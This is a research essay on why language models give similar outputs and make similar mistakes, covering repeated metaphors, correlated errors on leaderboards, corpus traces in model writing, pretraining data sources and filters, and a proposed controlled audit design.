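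*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) measured repetition after each training stage in four open models from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, using the same 100 requests as *Artificial Hivemind*. After fine-tuning, the average similarity among a model's responses to the same request was already above 0.7 for most requests. Later stages, including preference training, raised it only modestly. The set of requests that drew the most uniform responses changed little from stage to stage.

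To find out whether fine-tuning had created the repetition, the team fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which involved the five test topics. For four of the five topics, the resulting model still clearly used one comparison more than others. The team then added one example for each topic and trained the model again. When the added example used the comparison that was already most common, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's metaphors, depending on the topic. Examples that compared the topics to food had no such effect. After training on an example that described time as a sandwich, the model still described time as a river in 48% of its responses.

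Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. However, their model did learn an implausible comparison for time once the fine-tuning data contained five to seven copies of it, which limits this conclusion. A teacher model that writes a large fine-tuning set could easily repeat its most common comparisons that often.

They also tested base models directly. The responses varied when they asked for a metaphor in the plainest way, but each model repeated certain metaphors when they put "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot might say, before the same request.

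| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

The three models, which come from different organisations, have the same favourite metaphor for two of the five topics. Even when models share a favourite, most of their answers may differ. If we draw one metaphor about doubt from Llama and one from OLMo, both will mention a shadow in only about 15% of such pairs. For metaphors about time, OLMo and Qwen would both use a thief in about 65% of pairs, while Llama would nearly always use a river. Each base model repeats itself a great deal, but agreement between models varies by topic and by pair.

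The experiment suggests that the favourites exist before preference training, which makes pretraining data a more plausible cause. But it can't separate the effect of human-written web pages from that of text that a teacher model wrote or a filter selected. Recent pretraining corpora also contain chatbot answers. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to settle on its favourites, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have included more instruction-style text. They did not analyse the corpora in detail, but a preliminary check indicated that a comparison's frequency in a corpus does not by itself predict whether a model will favour it.

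### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes matter more than shared metaphors to a user who checks one model's answer against another's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in the published results of two leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. Both use multiple-choice questions from the MMLU family of exams.

Kim, Garg and colleagues took the questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. Counting agreement on all questions would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions, whatever their training data.

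| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

*Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a different correction. As Kim, Garg and colleagues describe it, the measure counts all questions, including those that both models answer correctly, and adjusts for each model's accuracy. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose different ones.

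One way to adjust agreement between models for their accuracy is to measure how far it exceeds chance. Suppose two models each independently answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. If they choose among the three wrong options at random, they will give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their agreement is 9.7 points above chance out of a possible 34.7, which gives an adjusted score of 0.28.

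Both teams found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In a regression by Kim, Garg and colleagues on HELM data, two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy choose the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Sharing a company adds only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company adds 6.6 points and sharing an architecture adds 7.6. Many models on that leaderboard are probably fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so the architecture effect may partly reflect shared pretraining data.

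But the random baselines are too low, because wrong answers are rarely equally tempting. If three quarters of all wrong answers go to one option and the rest divide evenly between the other two, two models that err independently will agree 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the HELM average. Exam writers include tempting wrong answers on purpose, so the wrong answers that people choose would be a better baseline than random ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and so more attractive to accurate models.

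Errors in the answer key could also make accurate models look more alike. Suppose the key is wrong for five questions, and two strong models answer all five correctly. Both are marked wrong on those five and on five others. They will agree on the first five and, if they choose at random among three wrong options, on about a third of the others, for an agreement rate of 67%. Two weak models that are both marked wrong on 50 questions, including the same five, would agree on about 40% at most. The strong models' rate is higher because the questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of their supposed mistakes.

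One result on HELM is hard to explain in either of these ways. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got the same 22% or so of the exam's questions wrong, and they gave the same answer on 99.87% of those questions. By the same measure, two Llama models agreed on 97%, and Kim, Garg and colleagues describe one of those as based on a close relative of the other. The researchers know of no publicly stated relationship between text-unicorn and Palmyra. Agreement that close suggests a common model behind both sets of answers, or a mistake in the leaderboard's records, rather than similar choices of web pages.

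In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. People rated a quarter of the pairs, and the team measured whether two models departed from the human ratings in the same direction. The correlation was about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. Errors in the human ratings may explain some of this correlation. If a person rates a good candidate too low, accurate models will all appear to rate that candidate too high.

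The ratings still show that similar judgements could leave more applicants without any interview. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a different model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently and at random. Some of those rejected by every employer were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% figure overstates the harm, but the models' rejections were clearly far from independent.

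### Traces of the corpus in a model's writing

Models can share ideas and mistakes and still write in recognisably different ways. Mansour and Heckel tested this using text generated from a single starting token by the three base models trained on RefinedWeb, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the right corpus for 89.2% of the generated texts, almost matching its accuracy on text from the corpora themselves.

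Because the classifier wasn't trained on any model's writing, it couldn't rely on quirks that the models didn't get from the corpora. The features that separate the corpora must have passed into the models almost intact. Models trained on DCLM and FineWeb-Edu evidently write differently, even though language models played a part in both filters.

The same method can roughly recover the proportions of a training mixture. Mansour and Heckel tested this on two models with published mixtures, one with four sources and one with seven. They classified the models' output by source, and the resulting shares were close to the true ones for most sources. The most common error was confusing C4 with other Common Crawl text. A seven-way classifier assigned almost none of the four-source model's output to scientific papers or Stack Exchange, neither of which was in that model's training data.

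These results are strong evidence that filtering does not make all models the same, though they concern style and subject matter more than knowledge. For example, a classifier could recognise DCLM's model by its line breaks. Models with different line breaks could still miss the same exam questions, and this experiment did not compare their mistakes.

Chat models are harder to study this way, because a chatbot that receives a single token tends to reply with a greeting. Mansour and Heckel instead gave the same prompts to seven chat models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The prompts came from OpenHermes 2.5, the collection that DCLM's developers used in their reference set. Mansour and Heckel trained a small classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on 400 more. It could distinguish the models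 fairly well in all but one pair.

### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o

The exception was DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which the classifier confused 48.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A much stronger classifier, built on a model with eight billion parameters, reduced the error to 30%. An accuracy of 70% means that the total variation distance between the two sets of answers is at least 0.4, so the small classifier had missed substantial differences. The stronger classifier was still less accurate on this pair than on GPT-4o and a Qwen model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers, which it told apart 80% of the time.

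Mansour and Heckel then tried prompts from two other public collections, Alpaca and UltraChat. Both classifiers separated DeepSeek-V3 from GPT-4o considerably better on these. If the two models were alike because their developers used the same web text or had the same idea of a helpful answer, the models should be about as alike on all three collections. Mansour and Heckel therefore suggest that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. This would also fit OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek trained on output from OpenAI's models.

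Other explanations remain possible. OpenHermes, with answers largely from GPT-4, was already public. DeepSeek could have trained on those answers without querying GPT-4o, and GPT-4o may well write like GPT-4. Such answers might also have entered DeepSeek-V3's training data through web pages.

The collections could also differ in the kinds of request they contain, and any two models are harder to tell apart on requests that leave little room for variation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other pairs were easy to tell apart on OpenHermes. We would need the same pairs' results on Alpaca and UltraChat to know how much it matters.

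Measures based on ideas also don't show this pair to be unusually similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, DeepSeek-V3 had an average similarity of 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Those figures come from different requests and a coarser measure, so they don't contradict the classifier's result, but they make it risky to infer a shared teacher from similar content alone.

### Other causes of similarity

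Developers share more than filters and teachers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models' legal judgements with people's, points to overlapping web data, similar architectures, the same objective of predicting the next token and similar fine-tuning methods. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic text, but leave the causes of the similarity to future work.

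Models can give the same answer because it is correct, and this is the easiest cause of similarity to control for. Kim, Garg and colleagues exclude correct answers, Goel and colleagues adjust for them, and open-ended requests have no single correct answer.

Fortier and colleagues' comparison of training stages suggests that preference training adds little to the repetition within a model. But they measured only repetition after each stage, and two models can each become more repetitive without becoming more alike. Preference training could therefore still make models from different companies more similar.

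**Architecture** has some effect in the regression on shared mistakes, although the models with different architectures also made similar mistakes. Nearly all large language models are transformers, so there are few other architectures to compare. The corpus traces show that transformers can write quite differently when their training data differ, so a common architecture does not by itself make all models write alike.

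The influence of benchmarks is much harder to separate from that of filters. Both leaderboards use questions from the MMLU family, and developers often choose filters because they raise MMLU scores. If the best developers had all adopted similar filters, we would expect high-scoring models to make similar mistakes. We would expect this equally if the developers had reached those scores by other means, because their models would still get the same hard or badly written questions wrong.

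None of these comparisons separates the effects of filters and teachers from the effect of the common web. That would require training models with the same architecture and training budget on differently filtered versions of the same crawl, then counting the mistakes they share. The three base models in the corpus-trace experiment come fairly close, but they differ in size and amount of training as well as in filtering. Until someone makes such a comparison, we can infer little about filters from an answer like "time is a river". People wrote it on web pages long before anyone trained a quality classifier, and two developers with entirely different filters could both have kept it.

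## Whether different raw sources make corpora independent

Most of the corpora in the earlier comparisons come from Common Crawl, so a developer who wants independent data might start with other sources. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of about 2 trillion tokens, taken largely from libraries, government archives, scientific papers and code. They compared it with the 1,000 biggest websites in FineWeb and found that fewer than 2% of the pages and 1% of the domain names matched.

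Different sources can clearly supply different documents, but it is less clear whether the corpora stay as different after their developers process them with the same tools. The table groups the evidence by what two corpora share.

| | Same filter and teacher | Different filter or teacher |
|---|---|---|
| **Same raw source** | Two random halves of one corpus have practically the same distribution | DCLM and FineWeb-Edu share few pages, and a classifier tells them apart 98.5% of the time |
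| **Different raw sources** | No direct test | Common Corpus shares under 2% of pages with FineWeb's biggest sites |

Passing different raw sources through the same filter is the combination that matters most, because it describes developers who collect text separately and then process it the same way. A brief search found no study that tests this combination by comparing the filtered results for overlap, distribution or shared errors, though two projects come close.

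The HPLT project ran crawls from Common Crawl and from the Internet Archive, a digital library that also saves web pages, through the same pipeline. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) compares how much text each crawl yielded and how human inspectors judged its quality. Common Crawl supplied less than 20% of the input by size but more than 60% of the finished text. The Archive's newest wide crawls made up 32% of the input and about 11% of the output. A corpus can therefore take four fifths of its input from elsewhere and still consist mostly of Common Crawl pages. The next version, *HPLT 3.0* (2025), kept the Archive's wide crawls and added many more Common Crawl snapshots. It also kept trafilatura, the extraction tool FineWeb uses, with new settings.

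In the other near case, Ben Allal and colleagues applied one classifier, trained on Llama's ratings, to both their own collection of mathematical web pages and an existing one, InfiMM-WebMath. However, both collections come from Common Crawl, and the team had used InfiMM-WebMath to decide which websites to search. They also compared only the benchmark scores of models trained on the two collections.

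### How far a new source is from Common Crawl

Two crawlers of the same web can collect different parts of it. *ClueWeb22* (2022) describes 10 billion pages from a commercial search engine's crawl and compares them with Common Crawl's snapshots for July and August 2022. The two snapshots contained different addresses but covered a similar part of the web. ClueWeb22's pages overlapped less with both snapshots and were spread more widely across domains.

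Common Crawl decides what to visit partly by how well linked a site is, and many large sites limit how many requests they accept from a crawler. Corpora built from different months of Common Crawl therefore over-represent the same websites, even if few of their pages match.

A collection of PDFs may reflect those preferences too. *CCpdf* (2023) describes a collection of files found through Common Crawl's index. FinePDFs, a much larger collection that Hugging Face released in 2025, also starts from PDFs in Common Crawl. Such collections add reports and papers that ordinary web corpora leave out, but the files still come from sites covered by the same crawler. *RefinedGAW* (2026) instead draws on a separate archive of German academic websites and includes both their web pages and their PDFs.

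### Openly licensed corpora

Common Corpus contains many scanned books and newspapers, which most web corpora lack. The software that turns scans into text makes mistakes, so Langlais and colleagues built a correction model on top of Llama 3 8B. The model mostly stays faithful to the original, but it can rewrite parts of badly damaged pages in its own wording. Llama 3 models therefore both rated pages for FineWeb-Edu and corrected text for Common Corpus. This is a weaker connection than a shared quality classifier, because the correction model doesn't choose which documents to keep. Common Corpus also has a toxicity classifier trained on 2 million machine-generated labels.

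Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected 8 terabytes of English text from 30 openly licensed or public-domain sources and avoided text written by language models. Two familiar filters return later in their recipe:

- They used DCLM's classifier on web pages, with a threshold so low that it removed only noisy text.
- They filtered code by SmolLM2's method, which relies on Llama 3's ratings, again with a looser threshold.

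The Common Pile team also gave more weight to sources that produced better small models, and tested those models on nearly the same benchmarks as the FineWeb team. Guilherme Penedo, first author on the FineWeb paper, and Loubna Ben Allal, first author on the SmolLM2 paper, also worked on the Common Pile.

Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on the Common Pile scored higher than the one trained on FineWeb on MMLU and ARC, but significantly lower on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA. They attribute the weakness on HellaSwag to a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports in the Common Pile.

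FineWeb-Edu has a similar pattern of strengths, though its developers built it by filtering Common Crawl for educational value. Openly licensed text includes many papers and official documents, so requiring an open licence can have much the same effect as requiring educational content. Two corpora with different sources and filters could therefore produce models with the same weaknesses.

Openly licensed collections may also resemble one another. Common Corpus and the Common Pile both take code from The Stack, discussions from Stack Exchange, articles from Wikimedia and old books from the Internet Archive. But Kandpal and colleagues left OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, out of the Common Pile because they didn't trust its licence information, while Langlais and colleagues relied on it for Common Corpus. Openly licensed text is also scarce, and Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat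 some sources up to 16 times to train a model on 2 trillion tokens.

In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to the usual sources. Their 211-billion-token corpus favours permissively licensed and government text, but they took its web pages from existing corpora, including Nemotron-CC. They added rephrased web pages, along with many instructions and worked solutions written by language models. They used only teacher models with permissive licences, a restriction that also shaped NVIDIA's choices.

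A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of this text came close to DCLM's average on ten tests. On HellaSwag and PIQA, it scored about the same as a model trained on the Common Pile, and both scored below models trained on ordinary web corpora. The new licensing rules changed which pages entered the corpus, but much of the processing was done before they were applied.

### Corpora in other languages

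Corpora in different languages share almost no identical documents, but they can still be skewed towards the same subjects and formats, depending on how developers adapt their filters.

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, filtered FineWeb2 web pages in 20 languages. They trained a separate classifier for each language, but took the reference examples of good text for all of them from the same few multilingual collections of exam questions, instructions and conversations. One was MMLU, which professional translators had put into 14 languages, so the reference examples for those languages included the same exam questions.

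Their method matched the MMLU score of unfiltered FineWeb2 with 15% of the training tokens. The result is impressive but partly circular, since MMLU served both as an example of good text and as a test. They trained each classifier against ordinary pages in its own language, so the classifiers may rank subjects differently.

Messmer and colleagues also mention a more direct transfer, in which Martins and colleagues used translation to train a multilingual filter on FineWeb-Edu's English scores. Llama 3's ratings of English pages therefore help determine which pages are kept in other languages.

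Wang and colleagues worked with Chinese text, a separate raw source from that of English corpora. They also used a different rater from FineWeb-Edu's but gave it nearly the same prompt. Before that step, they applied another classifier, which estimated how likely reliable sources such as Wikipedia, e-books and news articles were to refer to a text. Both standards of quality are familiar from English corpora.

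### Remedies and their costs

Developers can also broaden a corpus without adding sources outside the crawl. Su and colleagues tested one way, which was to combine classifiers. They took the pages that each classifier rated highly in 13 Common Crawl snapshots and trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. The combined selection uses DCLM's classifier and NVIDIA's two. The last column leaves out Social IQa, a test of social common sense.

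| Pages chosen by | Share of tokens | MMLU | Average of nine other tests | Average without Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 8% | 55.4% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| DCLM's classifier | 11% | 56.0% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| NVIDIA's, Mixtral ratings | 9% | 53.2% | 58.1% | 59.6% |
| NVIDIA's, Nemotron ratings | 14% | 54.9% | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| Three classifiers combined | 25% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 61.1% |

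Combining the classifiers raised the share of text labeled high-quality to 25% without an obvious loss in scores. However, the small gain in the nine-test average depends on Social IQa. The models trained on data selected by DCLM's classifier and by NVIDIA's Nemotron classifier scored only about 34% on that test, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Without Social IQa, DCLM's classifier does slightly better than the combination.

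Combining several filtered datasets gives a developer a more varied corpus, but not necessarily one more independent of a competitor's, because the competitor may combine the same datasets. SmolLM2 and OPEN-1B were both trained on a mix of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, which made their web text much more alike than if each developer had chosen a different one of the two.

In the SmolLM2 team's tests, mixing two corpora lowered scores only slightly compared with using the better one alone. A model trained on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM scored 37.0% on MMLU, against 37.5% for FineWeb-Edu alone, and 62.2% on HellaSwag, against 62.3% for DCLM alone. Its largest shortfall from the better corpus on any of six tests was 1.6 points, on CommonsenseQA.

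**Domain quotas**, which fix how much of each topic and format enters a corpus, improved the results of both filters in experiments by Wettig and colleagues. To find the quotas, they trained 1,024 models of 50 million parameters on a billion tokens each. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, this search took about 1.8 times as much compute as training one of their final models. That would be a trivial share of the compute needed to train a large commercial model, but Wettig and colleagues caution that quotas found with small models may not suit larger ones.

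Developers could reserve part of a corpus for text that quality filters tend to remove, such as personal blogs and comment sections, instead of setting quotas to improve scores on the usual benchmarks. No experiment has measured the downsides of doing this.

Varying the teacher also seems to lower benchmark scores very little. NVIDIA's two classifiers learned from different raters, and their nine-test averages differ by only 0.1 points, or 1.4 without Social IQa. Maini, Dorna and colleagues found that the choice of teacher for rephrasing has little effect on scores. Rescoring a whole corpus takes more effort. Wang and colleagues used 9,700 hours on Nvidia's A100 processors to score about 1.5 billion Chinese documents. A new rater may also share an old one's preference, since both of NVIDIA's classifiers favoured encyclopaedic style.

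Keeping **unfiltered or lightly filtered text** can lower benchmark scores more. Su and colleagues compared training on all of Nemotron-CC with training on its highest-quality 1.1 trillion tokens. After a trillion tokens of training, the model trained on the full corpus scored 53.0% on MMLU and 75.9% on HellaSwag, while the one trained on the subset scored 59.0% and 76.6%. Some of the MMLU gap may come from questions and answers written by a teacher model, which made up a large part of the subset. The full corpus has about seven times as much distinct human-written text as the subset, an advantage that should grow in longer training runs.

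Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Curió-Edu 7B*, tested a similar choice in Portuguese and found that the benefit of filtering depended on the model. They continued training Llama 2 on either 100 billion tokens of web text or two passes over 10 billion tokens with high educational or scientific scores. On a Portuguese benchmark, the model with 7 billion parameters scored 3.0 points higher with the filtered text, using a fifth of the training. The model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 0.7 points higher with the unfiltered text, and its filtered version lost 3.9 points on text understanding and 6.4 on ethics.

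Unfiltered text preserves informal writing, but it doesn't make two developers' corpora independent if both take it from the same crawl. These experiments measured only benchmark scores, so they show roughly how much each remedy lowers those scores, but not how many shared mistakes it would prevent.

### The effective number of independent sources

Shared mistakes matter because they limit what a user gains by consulting more models. Suppose a user asks *n* models to rate an applicant and averages their ratings. If the average correlation between two models' errors is *r*, the average rating is about as reliable as one from

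*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models. To see why, divide each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If *r* is 0.6, the shared part accounts for 60% of the variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread. Averaging five models leaves that 60% unchanged but reduces the individual part from 40% to 8%. The remaining variance is 68% of one model's, and 1/0.68 is about 1.47.

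| Correlation of errors | Five models count as | Ten models count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.67 |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from five models to ten adds less than a tenth of an independent source. Reducing the correlation to 0.3 would help far more than adding any number of similar models.

The formula assumes that the models' errors have the same variance, that the user weights the models equally, and that the models have no common bias. If every model rates every applicant two points too high, averaging can't correct this, even if their remaining errors are independent. For majority votes on right-or-wrong answers, the formula is only a rough guide, because the result also depends on how often three or more models fail together.

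The value of *r* must be a correlation between errors. When two models on the HELM leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That doesn't mean *r* is 0.6, because the figure leaves out questions that at least one of the models got right. The résumé test by Kim, Garg and colleagues gives a more suitable value, a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, 20 models would count as only 1.5 independent ones, although errors in the human ratings may have inflated the correlation.

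### An audit that changes one thing at a time

The formula can't separate the effect of shared data from the effects of shared architecture or difficult questions. Researchers could separate them by building a baseline corpus and changing only its source, filter or teacher, keeping everything else the same. In this design, the teacher only rephrases text, and the model that trained the quality classifier counts as part of the filter.

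| Corpus | Raw source | Quality filter | Rephrasing teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Common Crawl | FineWeb-Edu's | Llama 3.1 8B |
| New source | Search-engine crawl | FineWeb-Edu's | Llama 3.1 8B |
| New filter | Common Crawl | DCLM's | Llama 3.1 8B |
| New teacher | Common Crawl | FineWeb-Edu's | Mistral 7B |
| First control | Common Crawl | None | None |
| Second control | Search-engine crawl | None | None |

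All six corpora would go through the same text extraction, basic rules and deduplication. The researchers would use one rephrasing prompt and train every model on the same number of tokens. The two controls would show how different the sources were to begin with. If the baseline and new-source corpora were closer to each other than the two controls were, the filter or teacher must have made them more alike. Measuring the distance before rephrasing as well would separate the filter's effect from the teacher's.

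The researchers would count overlap before rephrasing, since rephrased texts rarely match word for word. For two filters on Common Crawl, they would compare the number of shared pages with the number expected from each filter's keep rate. For the two sources, they would find the pages that both crawls contain and then check which of those each filtered corpus kept.

To compare distributions, researchers would remove formatting and train a classifier to identify which corpus each text came from. They would also compare the proportions of topics and formats.

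To measure shared errors, the researchers would need to train two models with the same architecture on different random samples of each corpus. They would group questions by difficulty, using a separate set of models, and calculate the correlation of errors within each group. The pair trained on the baseline corpus would show how often models fail together when their data have the same distribution. If models trained on the baseline and new-source corpora failed together almost as often, but those trained on the two controls did so much less, the shared processing would be a likely cause.

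The questions would have to be fairly easy, because models that guess will appear independent regardless of their training data. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with most corpora, models with 1.7 billion parameters scored close to chance on MMLU, so ARC-Easy might work better.

Messmer and colleagues needed about 1,100 hours on H100 processors to train a one-billion-parameter model on 119 billion tokens. Training twelve such models would take about 13,200 hours, roughly a sixth of what the FineWeb team used for its experiments. Filtering and rephrasing would take additional compute.

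Changing one thing at a time could miss effects that depend on a combination. Changing the teacher might have little effect on the pages that FineWeb-Edu's filter selects, which may already read like encyclopaedia entries, but a large effect on the more conversational pages that DCLM's filter tends to select. Testing all eight combinations of two sources, two filters and two teachers, along with the controls, would require 20 models and about 22,000 hours of training.
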